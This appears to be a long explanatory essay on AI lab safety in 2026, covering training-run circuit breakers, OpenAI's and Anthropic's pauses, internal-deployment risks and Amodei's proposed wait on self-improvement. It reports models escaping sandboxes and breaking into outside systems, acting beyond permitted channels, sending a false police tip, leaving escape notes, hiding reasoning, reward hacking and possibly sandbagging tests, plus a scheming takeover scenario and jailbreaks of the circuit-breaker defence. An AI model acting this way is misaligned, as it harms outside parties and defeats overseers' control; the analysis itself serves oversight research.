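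The company could instead stop all 1,009 runs automatically. Let C be the loss from stopping a harmless run, and D the damage avoided by stopping a dangerous one. Automatic stopping is worthwhile if 9D is greater than 1,000C, so a dangerous run must do at least 111 times as much damage as a needless stop. That seems likely if a needless stop loses an hour of computing and a dangerous run might break into another company. But alarms would arrive every 86 seconds on average, so the company could not halt all its training for each one. It would need much stronger evidence to do that than to stop a single run.

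A second check can increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a more expensive monitor looks only at the 1,009 flagged runs, confirms 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and dismisses 99 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones, which a small team could investigate properly, but the two monitors together miss about 2 of the 10 dangerous runs instead of 1. OpenAI's sequence of classifiers and investigators works the same way. The improvement is smaller if both monitors tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if one company trained them on similar examples.

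### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also stopped whole categories of work. In July, agents in its internal tests broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from producing output for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July, although OpenAI announced it only on 18 August.

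OpenAI restarted gradually, which corresponds to the half-open state of a software circuit breaker. It soon restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then considered each kind of work separately, giving priority to safety and alignment research. In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

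The second pause followed the incident of 20 September. A model was supposed to complete a search exercise offline, but when it could not find the answer, it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it sent one test question and then 18 requests for help.

The model did little damage by asking a chatbot for help, but OpenAI's safety case had assumed that it could not reach the live internet, and other runs may have depended on the same restrictions. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided that it would not restart until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming.

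The second condition turned out to matter. After July, OpenAI had kept some network connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If OpenAI had repaired only the gap that the model used in September, it would have restarted with many others open.

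Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, using a stored collection of web pages instead. OpenAI said it would keep this restriction until better safeguards justified wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI itself decided whether it had met its own conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

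### Does an improvised pause count?

Someone has to decide in advance what will trip a circuit breaker. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a proposal for companies to define the events that should trigger a response and write a playbook that gives each person a role. The proposal concerns models already in public use, but the same preparation would help in research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' safety policies share.

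The first pause does not meet this standard. OpenAI's August account describes a response to an emergency and mentions no threshold that had required a two-week pause. In September the company had a rule for stopping a single run, but staff did not apply it in time. As with the first pause, OpenAI decided on the wider pause after the event, but this time it published its restart conditions while the pause was still in force. Both pauses were closer to emergency management than to a circuit breaker.

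Improvised pauses are useful because no list of triggers will cover everything. US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although no price had crossed a threshold. But an improvised pause depends on executives being willing to stop when stopping is most expensive. OpenAI did so twice, which is some evidence of willingness, but both times it had already suffered a security failure. It might be slower to act on a warning that no incident had yet confirmed.

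### Lessons from stock markets

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades and publish their thresholds, so researchers can study how well automatic halts work. The US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, though neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

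The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as covid-19 spread. The index ended those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent, and its losses never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A working group of the exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market. That is plausible, but prices fell further after three of the four halts, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

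China's experience was much worse. Its breaker, which first applied on 4 January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both halts occurred on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the 15-minute halt, prices fell the remaining 2 percentage points in about six minutes on 4 January and about two minutes on 7 January. The regulator suspended the system that evening, on its fourth day.

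Many people blamed the "magnet effect". Investors who want to sell today, and fear that the market is about to close, have a reason to sell at once, and if many do, they push the price towards the threshold. Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a breaker can make prices more volatile, and so more likely to reach its threshold.

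Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether traders rush to trade before a halt. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2004) found that they did before the US halt of October 1997. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such rush in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction instead of a full halt, which gave sellers less reason to hurry. The halts of March 2020 add little evidence, because three of the four came within minutes of the opening. The fall in China may not have been due to the breaker alone, because investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and prices fell further that month after the breaker was removed.

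China's thresholds were probably too close together and too close to ordinary price movements. An AI company could make the same mistake by building a breaker that stops too much work too often, and its staff would then press managers to switch it off. Researchers may also rush to start work before a halt they see coming. If they expect a long pause on Friday, they have reason to start their largest jobs on Thursday, when evidence of danger is already accumulating. A quick, narrow stop gives them less reason to do so.

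The comparison has limits, because the two kinds of breaker work differently.

| Part | US stock market | OpenAI's research jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The level of one public index | A monitor's judgement of a model's actions |
| Threshold | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent | A likely breach of a critical security boundary |
| Decision | Automatic | By the monitor or by staff |
| What stops | Trading in all US shares | Model output for one job |
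| Restart | After a fixed time | When staff judge it safe |

Everyone can see that an index has fallen by 7 per cent, but people can disagree about whether a model has done something dangerous, as they did in September. A market halt works by giving people time to think and find buyers, so 15 minutes may be enough, whereas a faulty model stays faulty until somebody repairs it. An exchange also stops every trader at once, while a company that pauses its own training leaves its rivals free to continue. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

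### A training method with the same name

Researchers also use "circuit breakers" for a way of training models to resist misuse, which does not involve halting jobs or deciding whether to restart them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often find a wording that it does not refuse. The circuit-breaker method is meant to disrupt the internal processes that produce harmful answers, however the request is worded.

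As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a representation. The method trains a modified copy of the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. Let h and h′ be the representations of a harmful text in the original and the modified model, and g and g′ those of a harmless text. Training reduces

L = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖g − g′‖

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising the first term pushes the modified model's representations of harmful text away from the original's. The second term measures the distance between the two models' representations of harmless text, so minimising it keeps ordinary behaviour much as it was. The weights a and b change during training to put more emphasis on the second term towards the end. When the finished model begins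 a harmful answer, it tends to break off or produce nonsense.

The method reduced compliance with harmful requests across a range of attacks by an average of 87 per cent in a small Mistral model and 90 per cent in a small Llama model, with little loss of ability. But Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later broke the defence in every case they tried in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, although their attack required access to the model's weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people often defeated this and similar defences by conversing with the model over several messages, even where automated single-message attacks had mostly failed.

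In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, including this one, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Few ordinary users would tailor an attack this way, but a determined criminal might. The method may still stop casual misuse, but a company that relied on it would also need a way to cut off a model that starts doing harm.

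## Is a model safe while it stays inside the company?

Learning fast inside a company and releasing slowly makes sense only if a model does less harm while only its developer uses it. This is clearly true of misuse by strangers, because criminals can't give instructions to a model they can't reach, but it is less clear for harm from the model's own actions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that model versions unavailable to the public had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

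### How an internal model differs from the released one

A company can run the same model with more or less protection. If Alder, the invented model, were on sale, customers would get a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, with classifiers to block requests that the training missed. Inside the company, testers might remove the classifiers and keep the training, as Anthropic did for the hacking tests it reported in July 2026. A helpful-only version has no classifiers and does not refuse dangerous requests. Testers need these less protected versions because a test of the fully protected model would measure the protection rather than what the model can do. The least restricted versions therefore exist only inside the company and at its testing partners.

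Internal models may also have wider permissions, which Stix and colleagues divide into reading, writing and executing. A model that reads the company's code to review it can learn how the monitoring systems work. A model that writes code can shape the training of the next model. If it also has permission to execute, it can run that code without waiting for an engineer. At the extreme, it could change its own weights or the systems that oversee it.

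Stix and colleagues called this part of their 2025 study speculative because companies had published almost nothing about their internal systems. Companies have since disclosed more, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case at Anthropic where unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

Developers have weaker reasons to test a model before internal use than before release. A faulty product drives away customers and damages a company's reputation, while a faulty internal tool may seem only to waste time. So employees may discover what a model can do by using it at work. Companies are also under pressure to weaken safeguards for their own staff, because safeguards can make a model less useful. Some companies may even let employees fine-tune their own versions, which colleagues then reuse without checking.

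A model also does different work inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A subtle mistake by a customer's copy of Alder spoils that customer's program, but the same mistake in the company's research code could distort the experiments the company uses to decide how to train Alder's successor. Staff might not notice, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

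### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no part in the exercise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was like a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't even passengers. Mistakes should be easiest to undo while models are in a research sandbox, as these were, but OpenAI could not undo a break-in at another company. OpenAI stopped the risky runs and paused some of its training.

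The day before it announced that incident, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended staff use of its long-running model. NDTV Profit reported that the model had posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although its instructions allowed it to communicate only through Slack. It posted benchmark results that OpenAI wanted to keep private. The post did little damage, and OpenAI restored limited use after improving its safeguards. But by Transformer's count, the public learned of it at least ten weeks late, and two months after OpenAI celebrated the same model's success in mathematics.

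OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of this. It resumed them after adding a classifier that can block attempted escapes.

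Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form when its practice copy failed to load, and another model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder, which the department's system flagged as spam. At least one case came from ordinary staff use rather than a test, when Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee.

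Anthropic judged the effects minimal and informed the agencies and the White House. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, its new measures blocked all the reported cases.

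Detecting the incidents was the slowest part. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the first three intrusions, and about seven months to find the fourth, which dated from January. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed.

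Serious intrusions were rare. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three, or about one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts, including many from training, found no others as severe. The low rate is reassuring about any single run, but the number of transcripts shows how much activity models can generate without any customers.

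People disagree about how much to blame the models. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two sceptics of technological catastrophe, finds little evidence that the models in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's security and the models. Its preliminary analysis is that the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and that they took harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

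If the only fault was a badly configured sandbox, a better sandbox would fix the problem. But a model that treats every barrier as part of the task will look for gaps in the better sandbox too. In one more encouraging case, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation.

### How staff could lose control of an internal model

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company loses control of a system it uses for AI research. In this scenario, progress is very fast and the system conceals a fault.

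Stix and colleagues illustrate how much AI could speed up research with a calculation. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If AI systems doing research raise that factor to nine, a year's normal progress takes only six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. This doubles the rate of progress, although Stix and colleagues describe it as tripling. Tripling would require a factor of 27 a year, with a year's normal progress every four months.

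In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. It measured the models' abilities, so its estimate is only roughly comparable with the earlier figure for the efficiency of algorithms.

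The concealed fault is scheming, which means that a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the scenario it develops like this:

1. The company gives a system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so the company gives it more computing power and more freedom.
2. The system runs into obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews or employees who try to change its goal.
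3. It gets round some of them and produces better results. Training rewards whatever led to those results, including the evasion.
4. After many rounds, acquiring resources and avoiding oversight have become stable habits, whatever the task. The system also deceives staff who might otherwise stop it.
5. It gains influence over computing clusters, other agents and the training of its successors. By the time anyone notices, copies are running throughout the company and its partners, and staff may be unable to regain control.

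Evidence supports the beginning of this story. Companies give AI systems broad research work, and in the incidents of 2026 models got round obstacles. Anthropic has also tested whether rewarding evasion makes a model more dangerous, by deliberately training one on 80 real training exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several public Claude models. This is good support for the third step, although the model only faced simulated targets.

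The evidence for lasting, concealed goals is weaker. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models schemed, but incompetently and in controlled settings. Transformer relays a Reuters report that a model inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. The notes are worrying, but they don't show that the model would pursue the same aim across tasks.

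Nobody has seen the last step happen. The case for expecting it depends on an argument called instrumental convergence: more resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all come to seek them. This argument shows that they would be useful to such a system, but not that training will produce a system that pursues them consistently and hides it well. But a system that did hide it well would leave little evidence, so the lack of observed cases doesn't refute the scenario.

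### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in detail that the models the company had in July, including one it had not released, were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. Its reasons are that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. If a model did have undetected misalignment that was severe and pervasive, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being either too weak to do the harm or well behaved.

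The report also rates a catastrophe from misalignment as more likely to arise through Anthropic's own use of its models than through customers' use. This complicates a policy of fast internal learning and slow release, because more of this particular risk falls in the stage where the company moves fastest.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring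 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because reassurance based on limited capability weakens with every improvement, while reassurance based on good safeguards might carry over to the next model. The models may already have been close to that limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

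Better tests would help only if models behaved the same way in tests as they do during real work. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and may also understand how staff monitor them. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform on it.

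Public use can provide some of the missing evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A model that stays inside the company has no such record, so delaying release can leave the company less sure about the model its staff are using. However, a good record with customers reveals little about what the model would do with the wider permissions it has internally.

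Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says Anthropic's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions.

### What the public and governments cannot see

Keeping an internal model secret has a downside even if the model never misbehaves. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available only in June. Selected defenders had access for part of that time, but everyone else was preparing for weaker technology than already existed. If METR is right in estimating that progress is now twice as fast, the downside is also growing, because a four-month gap now covers as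 much progress as an eight-month gap used to.

Outsiders normally track progress by testing products, which misleads them when the best models are not publicly available. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so the published estimate lacked much of the evidence behind it.

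Governments have the same difficulty. They can see that a company is building a large data centre, but Stix and colleagues point out that a company might make very fast progress through better software alone, which outsiders would not see. A government that doesn't know about a new hacking ability can't tell hospitals and power companies to prepare for it. Officials can learn things the public does not, but the US state laws that mention internal use leave companies largely free to decide what their reports contain.

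Secrecy also gives a few people control of the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes this risk in its other scenario, in which a company makes rapid progress in private and keeps its best system for its own use. The system does the work of a huge staff, so the company can outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry. An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access begin to use the system for their own ends, perhaps to write persuasive propaganda or find opponents' weaknesses. They need very few helpers, whereas past conspiracies needed many, any of whom might refuse or talk. If the armed forces have come to depend on AI, the group might be able to hack or paralyse them and seize power.

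A perfectly obedient model would serve the conspirators better than a misaligned one, so the tests and monitors that companies use to catch misbehaving models would not stop them.

There is evidence only for the conditions behind this scenario: companies have kept models to themselves for months, and some staff get access before others. The economic dominance and the coup are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues present them that way. The scenario also needs one company to stay well ahead of the rest, and GPT-5.5's arrival in the same month as Mythos Preview suggests that a decisive lead would be hard to keep. Such a lead would be easier to keep if AI research sped up so much that a few months meant a very large difference in ability.

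A more ordinary danger is a single dishonest employee. Transformer describes how an insider could pass a model's weights to a foreign government, or use a version without safeguards to organise a cyberattack. Outsiders might also steal the model. A company can reduce these risks by giving fewer people access, but then fewer colleagues can notice misuse. For example, if only the executives can use Alder, a junior engineer can't steal it, but nobody else can easily check what the executives do with it.

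### The case for keeping a model inside

None of this makes release safer in general. A company knows who its employees are, can record everything they do with a model, and can stop every copy from one place. Anthropic halted its hacking tests within a day of finding a problem.

Faults caught early also take little work to remove. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during the training of Mythos Preview that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, discarding three days of training, and changed the exercises that had encouraged it. No customers were affected, whereas OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update only after the public had been using it for days.

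Internal models also caused little harm in 2026. They broke into several organisations' systems and misused some websites, but nobody has reported lasting damage on the scale of a major criminal attack. If the public had had access to the same models without safeguards, criminals could have deliberately used them to attack targets. One OpenAI employee saw the suspension of the long-running model as a good sign for safety, because the company had taken away a tool its staff loved and accepted slower research.

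These are strong reasons to keep a dangerous model away from the public, but weaker reasons to use it freely inside the company. Stopping the model centrally does not undo what it has already done, and the number of people with access is a poor guide to the number at risk. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, for example, were exposed to models they had never chosen to use.

In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep training new models. It interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the dispute. Unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than public ones, researchers had found no reliable way to control them during internal testing, and some concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it, which makes them harder to monitor. According to Business Today, which summarised the report, some employees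 think the companies can still fix the problems, while others want them to stop training new models altogether. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how common each view is.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. It said it might slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to strengthen its security. OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases.

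Slower releases do not address the employees' main complaint, which is about models the companies are already training and using. Delaying pre-training comes closer to addressing it, because the company then has no new model to contain while it improves its security.

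## Should the delay apply to internal use as well?

Delaying a model's external release does not slow work inside the company, where the model can start helping to build its successor on the day its training ends. In 2026, several people proposed that developers delay this use too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known proposal on 30 November, when he called for a US law that would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models in this way.

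### How one model speeds up the next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, maintain the computers and oversee training. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If Alder, the invented model, takes over some of this work, the company finishes Alder's successor sooner. That successor is better at the same work, so the next model may take even less time.

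This feedback loop has fewer natural pauses than other ways of making progress. As the research organisation Forethought points out in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a company that needs more computing power has to wait for new chips or new investors. But it can use a better algorithm at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Forethought warns that one misaligned model in a fast loop could corrupt all its successors, and that each release could be such a large jump that society never learns from the harms of moderately powerful models.

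According to Anthropic's figures, its models already do much of its engineering. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

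Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on, though it is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model from November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had made mistakes, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

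Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than a factor of eight. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attributes this to bottlenecks, the parts of the work that the models do not speed up. If coding takes up a share f of research time and becomes s times as fast, research becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. For example, if f is one half (a made-up figure) and s is 8, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. With the same f, even instant coding would only double the speed of research.

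OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

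### Two companies, two findings

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is the best evidence that the loop already matters. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

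METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but said this figure was uncertain. If the speed rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's main doubts. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. It saw nothing that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible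 obstacles several times.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI research, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person's input. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

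That is about 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is compatible with no acceleration or a modest one, such as the 1.3 times at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the lab's faster progress to recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October report is better evidence than an interview remark, but it covers only the period before the newest models.

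The two companies may be progressing at different speeds, or their indexes may measure different things. In both findings, people are still in charge of the most important decisions. METR said AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a general rule for pacing progress. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the last of these would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

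The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei, who treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips work more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor without people intervening or understanding what it did. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it.

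The proposed law would fall between these extremes. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

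Anthropic is trying a shorter internal wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Alignment, safety and security work are exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to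 safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new frontier models.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a pre-training delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The article argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that outsiders never saw the original date.

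Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, Anthropic would need 26 waits of 14 days, or about four waits of 90 days, to gain one year.

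### How a wait changes the cycle

Suppose a company takes T days to build each model with the help of the last one, and all work on the next model stops during a delay of W days. Each cycle then takes T + W days instead of T, making it 1 + W/T times as long.

| Time to build a successor | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days (16% longer) | 180 days (twice as long) |
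| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (four times as long) |
| 7 days | 21 days (three times as long) | 97 days (almost 14 times as long) |

Anthropic's current cycle is probably nearer the top of the table. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. That suggests a new model every month or two, though the work on them may have overlapped.

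A fixed wait slows a fast cycle proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose Alder's first successor takes 90 days to build and each later model takes half as long as the last. Without a wait, the company builds six successors in 177 days, and the sixth takes less than three days. Nobody could study the fifth model properly before the sixth existed. With a 14-day wait before each successor, the six take 261 days, and staff have at least two weeks with every model. With 90-day waits, they take 717 days. However fast the research became, the company could complete at most 26 cycles a year with the shorter wait and four with the longer one.

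### Why the real effect would be smaller

In practice, staff could keep working on the successor during the wait by using the previous model. Suppose Alder would let them work 20 per cent faster than its predecessor does. In 14 days with the predecessor, they would do what takes 11.7 days with Alder, so the wait sets them back only 2.3 days. That lengthens a 90-day cycle by less than 3 per cent, instead of 16. A 90-day wait sets them back 15 days and lengthens the cycle by 17 per cent instead of doubling it. If Alder would double their speed, the two waits set them back 7 and 45 days. So the rule slows development more when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is also when the loop is more dangerous.

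In the seven-day cycle, staff could use the predecessor to finish the successor in 8.4 days, before Alder's 14-day wait ended. The wait would then no longer limit how many models the company could build. But it would still keep any model out of research until it was 14 days old, so a new ability or fault could not spread through the research immediately.

During the wait, a company's staff could also design experiments and prepare data for Alder to use on day 15. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a new model. Anthropic's wait begins when training ends, so a company following the same wording might use an unfinished checkpoint for research before then. Under Amodei's proposed law, it might divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was "significantly" better. A regulator could close the last two gaps by covering checkpoints and measuring improvement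 over a whole year.

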